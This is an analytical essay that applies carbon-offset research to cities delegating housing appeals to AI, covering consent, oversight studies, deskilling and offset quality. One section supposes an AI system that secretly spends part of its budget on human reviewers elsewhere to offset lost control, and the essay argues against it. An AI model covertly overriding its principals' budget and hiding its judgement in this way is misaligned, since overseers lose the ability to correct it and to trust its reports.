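He defends the last view, which he calls the Individual Limit Principle. Once you have replaced the fish you took, the lake is no worse off than if you had never lived there. It would be odd if you had to buy a second unit just because your neighbours bought none, which kept the price low.

Spiekermann and Berkey disagree less than they seem to. The neighbours' inaction lowers the price of reeds, but the reeds still restore fish to the lake. A boater who pays Ned to stay ashore, however, offsets by preventing harm that Ned had no right to do. Spiekermann's argument is therefore convincing for restoring offsets, but it mostly doesn't answer Berkey's complaint about forestalling offsets.

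Spiekermann also limits his principle to cases where the people causing the harm know what they are doing, it is clear what each should do, later action can reverse the damage, and the people who have done nothing so far can still make up for it. Where these conditions fail, as they may for governments planning decades ahead, he accepts that those who comply might have to do more than their share to prevent a disaster.

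Delegation may not meet the conditions. Nobody has measured how much control a city removes by automating its appeals, so it isn't clear what each city should do. If gradual disempowerment reaches a point where people can't recover control, cities that have done nothing will no longer be able to make up for it. A housing office that offsets only its own contribution might then be doing too little, although it would be unfair to make one office compensate for every other city.

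#### Buying only while it's cheap

Spiekermann's worry about cheap offsets is different and concerns motivation. He asks what rule a buyer is following and what would happen if more people did their share. Someone might resolve to offset all their excess emissions whatever the price. That is admirable, but not everyone can do it if there aren't enough projects. A better rule, which everyone could follow, is to exceed one's emissions limit only when one can offset the excess.

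Spiekermann suspects that many buyers follow a weaker rule, which is to offset as long as it's cheap. He argues that a system of this kind would collapse if it became popular, because the price would rise and these buyers would stop paying but might keep flying. He doesn't conclude that their present offsets do no good, and he admits that their real motives are an empirical question.

The housing office can apply the same test to its own plan. Suppose it saves £2 million a year in salaries by automating 10,000 appeals, and spends £1 million of that on funding the same number of hearings in another city, at £100 each. If other cities start funding hearings too and the price rises to £300, the office would have to pay £3 million, which is more than it saves. An office that is serious about restoring control would then hire officers again and automate only the appeals it could match. If it kept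 the AI system and cancelled the hearings instead, it would show that it had been following the weaker rule. To show in advance that it would restore control, the office could publicly commit to the first course before the price changes, and keep enough trained officers to make the commitment believable.

### Who could sell the claimants' say?

Goodin's question about the seller is more pressing when the thing lost is other people's say in a decision. Neither he nor the writers who answer him discuss delegation, so what follows applies their arguments to a new case. Clean air belongs to nobody in particular, but each claimant has an individual interest in having an officer hear their appeal, so there is somebody to ask for permission.

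The housing office employs the officers and can decide how they spend their day, but it doesn't own the claimants' hearings, any more than a court that employs a judge owns the right to a trial. Whoever buys the AI system, whether the office or the city's purchasing department, has an even weaker claim. The contract gives the buyer the use of software, and it can't transfer the hearings because the seller never owned them.

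A legislature has a better claim to grant permission. If it created the right to a human hearing, it can usually change that right after a public debate, and voters who dislike the change can replace the legislators. Its decision can make automation legitimate even for claimants who object, as with many other unpopular laws. But its authority over the pooled loss is limited, because it represents its own voters and permanent disempowerment would also affect people abroad and people not yet born.

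The legislature also needs to limit how long its permission lasts. Its authority depends on people being able to hold it to account, so it can't plausibly use that authority to end accountability for good. Caney and Hepburn's idea of a right to use something is more helpful here than it was for the atmosphere. The legislature could license the office to automate for five years, after which officers would take over again unless it voted to renew. The delegation would be temporary in practice only if the city still had trained officers when the licence expired.

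#### What consent would settle

Suppose the office asks each claimant to choose between an officer and the AI system, and explains the difference clearly. If 7,000 of the 10,000 choose the AI system and the other 3,000 keep their officers, those 7,000 have little to complain about, because they used their say rather than lost it.

The choice has to be real. If claimants who ask for an officer must wait a year and those who accept the AI system get an answer tomorrow, someone facing eviction doesn't have much choice. Paying people to agree raises a similar problem. A payment of £50 might be fair to a claimant who cares little about hearings, but it might also persuade mainly those who need £50. Goodin's worry that permission goes to whoever has the most money would then apply to a city buying agreement from its poorest residents.

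Consent also changes what the offset is for. If the 7,000 agree, the office doesn't need reviewers in another city to make up for their local loss, and if the 3,000 refuse, funding those reviewers doesn't turn their refusal into agreement. An offset could still matter as part of the bargain. For example, claimants might agree to automation on condition that the city fund a free advice service. Their agreement would make the trade acceptable, whether or not the service was worth as much as the hearings.

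The 7,000 can't consent on behalf of everyone who shares the pooled loss. Each may sensibly prefer a quick answer, even though their choices together add to that loss. Asking everyone in the world is impossible, and requiring their consent would forbid almost everything, including driving. An offset is most likely to be able to replace consent in cases like this. If it leaves everyone's prospect unchanged, nobody has to accept extra risk, although the office, like Carolina, might still be acting wrongly for some other reason.

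### When the AI system arranges the offset

So far the city has chosen the offset. Now suppose the housing office tells an AI system to take over the appeals and gives it a budget to run them. The system judges that this will reduce human control. It complies, but spends £1 million of the budget on human reviewers in another city without telling anyone.

One argument against this is that the system, by choosing the trade, takes another decision out of human hands. It has to judge how much control the claimants are losing, whether hearings elsewhere are a fair exchange, and whether the delegation should go ahead on those terms. These are decisions about how people govern themselves, so human control is supposed to cover them. When the system makes them, it adds to the loss that the trade was meant to offset.

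It might try to offset the extra loss too. Suppose the delegation costs 100 units of control and each decision to offset costs a tenth of whatever it offsets. The system then has to restore 100 units, plus 10 for having chosen that offset, plus 1 for having chosen the next, and so on:

100 + 10 + 1 + 0.1 + … ≈ 111 units

So the regress doesn't make the task impossible, though it would if each choice removed at least as much control as it offset. But the sum only addresses an objection about quantity, and the more serious objection is about authority. Nobody gave the system permission to decide what the claimants' hearings were worth, and 111 units of control elsewhere don't provide that permission.

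An AI system that arranges the offset quietly also hides a useful objection. If a human officer thinks a new rule is unjust but applies it anyway and gives to charity to make up for it, the officer's manager never learns that anyone saw a problem. Similarly, the people who ordered the delegation have good reason to want to know if the AI system thinks it needs an offset, because they might decide not to delegate at all.

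The system could merely propose a trade, telling the office what it expects claimants to lose and describing several ways to make up for it. People would still decide, and might decide better because they had learned of a loss they had overlooked. The city could also set the policy in advance, for instance by telling the system to fund one human hearing for every ten appeals it decides. The system would then be carrying out a trade that people had chosen. A vaguer instruction, such as "make up for any control we lose", would leave most of the important choices with the system.

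Officials who must approve a system's proposals can still lose most of their control over the decision in practice if the system offers only one option or if they approve everything it suggests. It helps if the proposal includes the option of keeping the officers and if someone other than the system estimates the loss of human control.

#### What the developers' documents imply

Two AI companies have published documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two of these values, harm minimization and human agency, bear on this case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the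 model's actions. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Neither description mentions offsets. An AI system that takes account of foreseeable consequences should presumably notice that claimants will lose their hearings, but noticing that harm doesn't give it permission to trade the harm for a benefit elsewhere. Human agency could seem to be a reason both for and against the trade, since more reviewers would help people in the other city contest decisions, while a secret trade would prevent people in this one from choosing.

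*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that favours proposing over acting. According to the passage, a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone really wants, or "what future society should choose". The model may raise overlooked consequences and help people reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz also reports a new note against getting round restrictions through delegation or indirect action. If the office had forbidden the system to spend money outside the city, the system could not properly ask another AI system to spend it there.

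OpenAI had taken a similar position before the update, explaining in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It did not want to train models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society. An AI system that funds reviewers because it has concluded that society needs more human control would be pursuing that kind of goal, even if the cause is good.

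OpenAI's later essay, *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), is more open to different readings. It proposes that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and ensure that people stay in control. Taken alone, the first goal might seem to allow a system to reduce one group's control if it gave more to another, but the second sounds more like a limit on such trades. The essay is about AI development as a whole, so it would be a mistake to treat either reading as an instruction to models.

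The other document is Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec, which he describes as a set of principles and rules of action. That difference doesn't settle the housing office's case, because one conscientious person might quietly make amends for an order they disliked, while another would think it presumptuous not to ask first.

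Asking permission first still leaves the question of whom to ask. If the system proposes the reviewers and the housing office agrees, the office has authorised the use of its own budget. The claimants have not agreed, and neither the office nor the system had the right to trade them away.

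## Acts that restore human control and how to test them

Even if a legislature licensed the delegation and the claimants agreed to it, the housing office would still need an offset that gives people real control over something. Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss offsets, but they list several ways to protect human influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, or tax AI revenue and use the money to keep people involved in important sectors. They could also make democratic processes faster and more representative, and require that people can understand what AI systems produce.

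Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The housing office has a smaller problem, since it only needs to make up for one delegation. For that purpose, their proposals suggest four kinds of act:

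- a right to a human decision that people can actually use
- trained staff who could take a task back from an AI system
- a public body with the power to inspect an AI system and switch it off
- a citizens' assembly, meaning a group of residents chosen by lot to study a question, whose advice the authorities act on

An act restores control only if people can use it to change what happens. All four acts can be formally in place without giving anybody control. For example, reviewers may approve whatever the AI system decides, and a council may ignore an assembly's report.

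### Reviewers who follow the AI system

The European Union already treats human involvement as a safeguard. Its data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and its AI Act includes a requirement for human oversight. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) recounts Green's 2022 argument that oversight policies for government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice.

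Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested oversight on 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. Some worked alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed its advice as often as the other group followed the fair AI's.

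That rate was 55%, according to an abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. Tossing a coin would match the advice half the time, so these professionals weren't simply following the AI. But they didn't correct its bias, as oversight is meant to do. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that "human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination".

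Other studies differ on how much people defer. In one trial that *Man and machine* (2026) reviews, judges followed a risk-assessment tool 70% of the time, but several other studies in the review found that people often overrode AI recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring experiment in which people picked a racially biased AI's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. This seems to be the University of Washington experiment that HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports. The qualified candidates in that experiment had equal credentials. People may follow advice more readily when they have no strong reason to prefer one candidate, so the 90% figure could overstate how often they would abandon a view of their own.

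The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were harder to sway. They judged whether a measurement in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher.

A judge who follows an AI system's advice 70% of the time isn't necessarily deferring to it, because the judge might have decided most of those cases the same way without it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tests for deference better by checking whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. The housing office could adapt this test by taking a set of old appeals and randomly attaching advice to allow or refuse each one. Suppose reviewers allow 75% of the appeals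 with advice to allow and 25% of those with advice to refuse. Then, assuming nobody deliberately does the opposite of the advice, the advice determines about half the decisions, and reviewers make only the other half themselves.

An average can still hide the claimants who most need help. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

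*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that offices tell reviewers they may override the system, train them on cases it got wrong, and show them how confident it is. It also says that overriding should not hurt a reviewer's career, which matters in an office that rewards staff for closing cases quickly. Reviewers could also decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites an experiment in which this reduced over-reliance, although people preferred designs that didn't force them to. At the housing office, an officer would have to read the whole file first, much as before the delegation, so a genuine human decision might use up most of the savings.

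Claimants also have to be able to reach the reviewer. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) reviews research on carbon offsets, including complaints procedures for people who live near the projects. Some procedures required a large fee or a trip to a distant office. Others required people to put their complaint in a letterbox at the developer's own premises. A city could make an appeal to a human reviewer equally useless by hiding the form or taking a year to answer.

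### Staff who could take the work back

A city can reverse a delegation only if somebody still knows how to do the job. Some of the best-known evidence on whether people lose that ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Afterwards, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies,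 and they had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but AI may not have caused it. Colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, and Venet Osmani, an expert on clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload might be responsible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and that they kept finding advanced adenomas at about the same rate. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classifies the result as a "signal", meaning a finding that rests on one study or on a design with other possible explanations.

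A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had each doctor work without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
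| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own trial had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would make a delegation easier to reverse. But the trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

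Laboratory experiments have found that even a few minutes of AI use can worsen people's later performance without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which involved 1,222 people, those who used AI for 10 to 15 minutes on maths or reading problems and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, though people who ask for help may differ from those who don't. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that such results don't establish a durable loss of skill. It also describes a study in which unrestricted AI harmed high-school students' later maths performance, while an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm.

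None of this research closely matches the housing office. The doctors kept doing colonoscopies throughout, but an officer whose appeals all go to an AI system stops hearing appeals, and may leave. Training may also stop before the AI system is ready, because people and firms that see automation coming no longer spend money on the skills it will replace. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

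To count trained staff as part of its offset, the office would need to keep them in practice. Officers could decide a random 1,000 of the 10,000 appeals each year without AI advice. The office could also switch the system off for a week each year to find out how many appeals its staff can handle. If they fall far behind, the city is less able to reverse the delegation than one would expect from the size of its staff.

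### Inspectors and assemblies

Oversight boards and elected bodies might survive while losing control of the AI systems that carry out policy. Kulveit and colleagues think those systems could become too complex for people to review without relying on still more AI. They propose stronger democratic institutions but don't measure their effects, and they list the effectiveness of such interventions as an open research question.

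Carbon markets provide evidence about who should pay an inspector. Under Joint Implementation, an offset scheme created by the Kyoto Protocol, host countries chose and paid the firms that audited their projects. Romm and colleagues report that the largest auditor checked projects that earned 78% of the credits. In a random sample, additionality claims were implausible for 77% of the projects it approved and questionable for another 17%. For the other auditors, the figures were 12% and 46%. The housing office should therefore not appoint or fund the body that inspects its AI system.

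The power to switch the system off is also much more useful in a city that has kept trained officers. If nobody else can decide appeals, an inspector who finds a serious fault must either leave the system on or leave thousands of people without an answer. Most inspectors would probably leave it on, so funding an inspector without funding the officers might restore very little human control.

A citizens' assembly faces a different problem, because its advice isn't normally binding. Suppose an assembly recommends that officers decide every appeal involving eviction. The recommendation has no effect if the council already planned to do this, or if it ignores the advice. The city could make an effect more likely by promising in advance to vote on each recommendation within three months and explain any refusal. It could also publish its own plans before the assembly meets, so that everyone can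 see what changed.

Kulveit and colleagues aren't sure that giving citizens more direct power would serve them better in the long run, since it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. If AI systems increasingly shape what residents believe, an assembly could faithfully pass on opinions that came from AI. It is also hard to say how many lost hearings an assembly offsets, since one recommendation that changes the rules for every city office might matter more than 10,000 hearings, and ten about the wording of letters might matter less than a single hearing.

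### Why so many carbon offsets failed

Hearings are easier to count, so suppose the office chooses a programme that promises 10,000 human-decided cases in other cities. Promises of this kind have often proved worthless in carbon markets. Romm and colleagues found that the most widely used programmes often overstate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more. They cite a 2024 analysis of 972 million tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all credits ever issued, which concluded that at least 812 million tonnes, more than five-sixths of the sample, probably didn't represent real reductions.

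Some kinds of project do better, including landfill gas capture and certain cookstove schemes. When offsets fail, it is usually because they lack additionality or permanence, or because of leakage or double counting. Any one of these problems, if serious, can remove most of the benefit.

#### Hearings that would have happened anyway

Additionality is hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without the payment. *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) partly solves this problem for Indian wind farms that sold offsets under the Clean Development Mechanism, the world's largest offset scheme. It looks for subsidised farms that were clearly better investments than farms that developers had built without this subsidy. Those subsidised farms were very likely worth building without it too.

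In the working paper, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2021), a subsidised wind farm fails the test if someone built a smaller unsubsidised farm in the same state and year, on a site with less wind and further from a grid connection. In 2011, for example, a subsidised 91.8-megawatt farm opened at Jangi in Gujarat. Ten miles away at Surajbari, a developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without the subsidy, although the site had less wind and was three miles further from a substation.

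Of the 472 subsidised farms, 265 failed this test, and they accounted for 52% of the approved offsets. The true share is probably higher, because a farm can be profitable without having an obviously worse neighbour. A lottery would have given such farms fewer offsets than the scheme's officials did. The results stayed similar when the researchers lowered the subsidised farms' estimated output and raised their connection costs by as much as 20% to account for possible hidden obstacles, such as trouble borrowing money.

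The same reasoning could apply to hearings. Suppose the programme pays a rich city with 40 trained officers to keep hearing appeals. If a poorer city nearby keeps its six officers without payment, the rich city would probably have kept its own too. The comparison is less reliable than for wind farms, because developers build for profit, whereas a city may keep its officers for reasons that don't show up in its budget, such as a mayor's promise or a union agreement.

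Payments can also encourage the harm they are supposed to prevent. Romm and colleagues describe factories that produced far more of a potent greenhouse gas once they could earn credits for dealing with it. If cities could earn money by not automating, some might announce automation plans they never meant to carry out.

A payment can backfire even when it does lead to a new project. In *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025) studied Chinese manufacturers that sold offsets under the Clean Development Mechanism, mostly by using waste heat, saving energy or switching fuels. The firms had forecast a 20% fall in emissions, but their emissions rose by 49% in the four years after a project began, compared with similar firms that hadn't applied (specified in an earlier draft, Chen, Ryan and Xu, 2024).

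Chen and colleagues estimate that 35 of the 49 percentage points arose because fast-growing firms were more likely to enter the scheme, and the other 14 because the projects made firms more efficient, which helped them expand. In VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), the three economists add that emissions also rose, by 25%, at firms whose applications failed. They recommend regulating emissions from all sources instead of paying firms to install particular technology.

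A programme that pays for reviewers could go wrong in the same way. The cities most eager to apply might be those with fast-growing caseloads, which plan to automate most of the new work. A city might also use its well-staffed appeals office to reassure voters while it automates decisions about parking fines and school places. Counting reviewers would miss both problems, so the programme should count the decisions made by people and by AI systems across the whole city.

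#### Hearings that disappear somewhere else

If an offset pays one landowner not to cut down trees, timber companies can cut down someone else's instead. Romm and colleagues cite research in which estimates of this leakage are typically above 70% and sometimes exceed 100%. Many programmes assume far less, including California's, which allows for 20% although published studies of American timber support a rate of 80% or more.

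Trained officers are scarce too. If the programme hires 20 of them from a third city, and that city then automates its own appeals, the programme has only moved human hearings from one city to another. Even if it poaches no one, the extra demand could raise officers' pay until another office decides it can't afford them. Leakage can also happen within a city that keeps all its human appeals but lets an AI system decide who is entitled to one. On a larger scale, Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence.

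Training new officers should cause less leakage than hiring existing ones. A programme could also reduce the demand for automation. Cookstove projects partly avoid the leakage that forest projects cause, because they reduce the need for wood instead of only restricting supply. In a housing office, clearer letters and fewer mistaken refusals would lead to fewer appeals and less pressure to hand them to an AI system.

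#### Hearings that stop too soon

A forest planted to offset a flight may burn down too soon, and often nobody checks whether the trees survive. Romm and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 174 tree-planting organisations, which found that only 18% mentioned any monitoring after planting and only eight discussed how many trees survived. Carbon stored underground stays there longer, but it needs monitoring too. At Norway's Sleipner gas field, faulty equipment caused the amount stored between 2017 and 2021 to be overstated by about 30%.

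Permanence may be easier to achieve for human control, because the offset mainly has to last as long as the delegation. If the housing office brings back its officers after five years, it might then stop paying for reviewers elsewhere, except to make up for any losses that spread in the meantime. But a two-year grant can't offset a delegation with no end date.

Reviewers might also keep their jobs but gradually stop deciding anything. Behaviour can change in either direction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then returned to their earlier habits over time. A test in the first month would therefore be weak evidence of how reviewers behave in the fifth year, so the office would have to repeat it, again attaching advice at random.

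#### Hearings that two cities count

If a project cuts emissions by 10 million tonnes, and both the country that sells the offset and the country that buys it count the cut, their records will show a combined cut of 20 million. The Paris Agreement forbids this in its own market. Either the seller adds the 10 million tonnes back to its official emissions total, or the buyer treats its payment as a contribution to the seller's efforts and doesn't count the cut.

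Suppose the housing office funds 10,000 hearings in another city that has promised all its residents a human appeal. The same hearings would then be counted twice, as the office's offset and towards the other city's promise. For the offset to be valid, the other city would have to provide another 10,000 hearings at its own expense or admit that it hasn't kept its promise. Few mayors would agree to that, and those who did would probably charge much more.

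The city can also count the same officers twice, once as reviewers and once as the reserve who could take over from the AI system. They may be able to do either job, but not both at once. If the system fails and they take over its 10,000 appeals, nobody is left to do the reviews.

### What remains of 10,000 hearings

The *quality fraction*, q, is the share of an offset's claimed benefit that is real. For human hearings, a simple version is:

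q = share that is additional × share that survives leakage × share that reviewers truly decide

Suppose the programme claims 10,000 human-decided cases. If 48% are additional, 4,800 remain. If leakage removes 20% of those, 3,840 remain. If reviewers truly decide half of those, the programme has restored 1,920 human decisions, so q is 0.192. To match the loss of 10,000 human decisions, the office would have to pay for 10,000 ÷ 0.192, or about 52,000, claimed cases.

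None of these inputs comes from real hearings. The 48% is an upper limit, because at least 52% of Indian wind-farm offsets failed Calel and colleagues' test. The 80% comes from California's allowance for leakage, which research suggests is much too low. The half is invented. The result is close to the one in six carbon credits that the 2024 analysis found to be real, but that match doesn't independently support it, because two of the three inputs also come from carbon offsets.

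Changing one assumption at a time has a large effect:

| Assumption | q | Claimed cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.19 | 52,000 |
| 80% of hearings leak instead of 20% | 0.05 | 208,000 |
| Reviewers truly decide 90% of cases | 0.35 | 29,000 |
| Two cities count the same hearings | 0.10 | 104,000 |

Multiplying the shares also assumes that the faults are unrelated. But the cities that would have dropped their hearings without the payment may also care least about them and press reviewers to approve the AI system's decisions quickly. The additional hearings would then be the least genuine, and q would be lower than the product of the shares.

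A human appeal in the housing office itself does well by these standards. The office knows that it planned to remove its officers, no other city will count the appeals, and officers who already work there don't have to be hired away from anyone else. It is unclear how many claimants use the appeal and whether the officer really decides. The office could learn more about both within a year, but the appeal would still prevent only part of the loss.

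Romm and colleagues found that many companies benefit from poor-quality offsets because the poor quality keeps the price down. Between 2020 and 2023, 87% of the offsets used by 20 of the largest buyers came from project types with a high risk of overstatement. A housing office that wants to automate has a similar interest in a generous estimate of q, so somebody else should make the estimate.

Buying more hearings makes up for a low q only if the estimate of q is roughly right. Suppose the programme is equally likely to be sound, with a q of about 0.38, or completely worthless. The average q is still 0.19, so 52,000 claimed cases would restore 10,000 human decisions on average, but the actual number would be either about 20,000 or zero. Dividing the money among several programmes would reduce this risk, unless they all failed for the same reason.

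## How large an offset would have to be

Once the housing office knows how much control it has to restore, it can divide that amount by q to find how many hearings to buy. Nobody has measured that amount for any delegation. The closest attempts come from people who pay for AI chatbots and wonder how much to donate in return.

### A dollar for every dollar

Ladish (2023), in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, announced that he would give $240 each to two AI safety organisations, MIRI and GovAI, to offset the $480 he expected to spend on ChatGPT over two years. He thought OpenAI and its rivals were recklessly building ever larger models, and that his fees helped a little to pay for this. When someone asked why he had matched his fees exactly, he said he had no principled reason, and that one-to-one was just a natural ratio for people to settle on without agreeing on it first.

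Ladish answered the objection that donors should simply do the most good they can by arguing that a public offset is a costly signal, which shows other people that the donor takes the danger seriously and so makes it easier for them to act together. A donation meant as a signal has to cost enough for people to notice, but it doesn't have to match the harm. A round number that others can copy may work better than an accurate one.

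But people can read the signal differently. Peter Hartree said that if someone told him they had done this, he would first think they had "taken their eye off the ball". Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, considered one subscriber's effect negligible compared with what the same person could achieve through their work. He added that the comparison doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, because greater danger makes the subscription more harmful and the work more valuable in the same proportion. Nanda's argument is a good reason not to agonise over $20 a month, but it is less reassuring for a city, because replacing its officers may affect human control more than anything else the city does.

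One commenter thought Ladish's one-to-one ratio was too low, because AI safety research was shorter of ideas and talent than of money. Another writer on the same forum thought that donating $10 a year, a twenty-fourth of Ladish's rate, would more than make up for a $20 monthly subscription. This writer had not thought hard about the number but suggested working it out by assuming that a 1% rise in safety spending cancels a 1% rise in spending on more powerful AI. On that assumption, if companies spend $24 on more powerful AI for every $1 that anyone spends on safety, a $24 fee calls for a $1 donation.

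### From a subscription to a share of the harm

Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, worked out a ratio in more detail. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) His model has five steps:

1. Start with the price of the subscription.
2. Estimate how much this revenue adds to the company's valuation, meaning what investors think the whole company is worth.
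3. Estimate how much more the company can then raise and spend.
4. Divide by the spending of all the leading AI companies, which gives the subscription's share of the industry's harm.
5. Multiply that share by the cost of cancelling all the industry's harm.

As a formula:

donation = fee × (valuation ÷ revenue) × (added spending ÷ valuation) × (cost of cancelling the harm ÷ industry spending)

Dickens found that a typical startup in 2025 was worth 7 times its revenue, while Anthropic had raised money at 36 times its revenue. He expected companies to raise between 5% and 20% of their valuation, and put the industry's spending in 2026 at $66 billion. The cost of cancelling the harm was the hardest input to estimate. He thought the AI safety community was spending $30 million to $100 million a year, and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough, which gives $300 million to $10 billion.

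Two sets of inputs based on these figures give very different answers:

| Step | Lower inputs | Higher inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $1 | $1 |
| Added valuation | $7 | $36 |
| Added spending | $0.70 (10%) | $7.20 (20%) |
| Share of the industry's $66bn | 1 part in 94 billion | 1 part in 9 billion |
| Cost of cancelling all the harm | $3bn | $10bn |
| Donation needed | $0.03 | $1.09 |

Someone paying $20 a month would therefore owe either about 64 cents a month or about $22.

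The $66 billion doesn't quite follow from the assumptions behind it. Dickens starts with the $63 billion that three companies raised in 2025 and assumes that they account for half of the industry's spending and that the money will last 18 months. These assumptions give $126 billion over 18 months, or $84 billion a year. Using $84 billion lowers the two answers to 2.5 cents and 86 cents, a small change compared with the gap between them.

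### Why the mean is so far above the median

Dickens entered his inputs as ranges, so the model produces a spread of answers. The median is 6 cents for each dollar of subscription, and the mean is 87 cents.

Multiplying uncertain numbers tends to push the mean above the median. Suppose a calculation multiplies three inputs, and each is equally likely to be a third of its best guess, equal to it, or three times as large. The answer can then range from a twenty-seventh of the best guess to 27 times the best guess. The median is still the best guess, but the mean is about three times as large, because the low answers can't fall below zero to balance the few very high ones.

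Dickens's mean of 87 cents depends on values more extreme than the ones he mentions. The higher inputs in the table are the largest he gives, and they produce only $1.09. If no answer were higher than that, and half were 6 cents or less, the mean would be below 60 cents, so some answers must be much higher. If the model's answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as products of uncertain numbers often roughly do, only about one in eight is above the mean.

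A subscriber who gives 6 cents per dollar has about an even chance of giving enough, but would fall far short in the unlikely cases where a subscription does the most harm. An offset is supposed to make up for *expected* harm, which includes those cases, so Dickens uses the mean. He then decided to donate $1 for every $1 he spent, which is the same ratio as Ladish's, because the model was imprecise and $1 was a round number.

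Donating the mean cost of cancelling the harm works when the doubt is about how much harm the fee does, but it is too much when the doubt is about how well donations work. Suppose we know how much harm a fee does, and cancelling it costs either 10 cents or $1, with equal probability. The mean cost is 55 cents. A 55-cent donation would cancel five and a half times the harm in the first case and about half of it in the second, an average of about three times the harm. An 18-cent donation would be enough to cancel the harm on average, although it would take $1 to be sure of cancelling it.

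How much a donor should give depends on what the offset has to achieve. Barry and Cullity require only that nobody's prospects are worse, so 18 cents might be enough to meet their standard. Someone persuaded by Buchak's view that people should be cautious with risks they impose on strangers would give closer to $1.

### The same model a year later

Dickens's spending figures date from 2025, and the industry has grown quickly since. Epoch AI, a research group, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion and a cash burn of $45 billion for the whole year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). That implies spending of about $80 billion, so OpenAI alone would exceed Dickens's figure for the entire industry. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3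 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), which adds about $17 billion in costs for those six months.

Counting data centres would make the total far larger. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) puts the big technology companies' expected infrastructure spending for 2026 at $745 billion. Adding this spending to the model would reduce one subscription's share of the harm, even though the subscription's effect would be unchanged.

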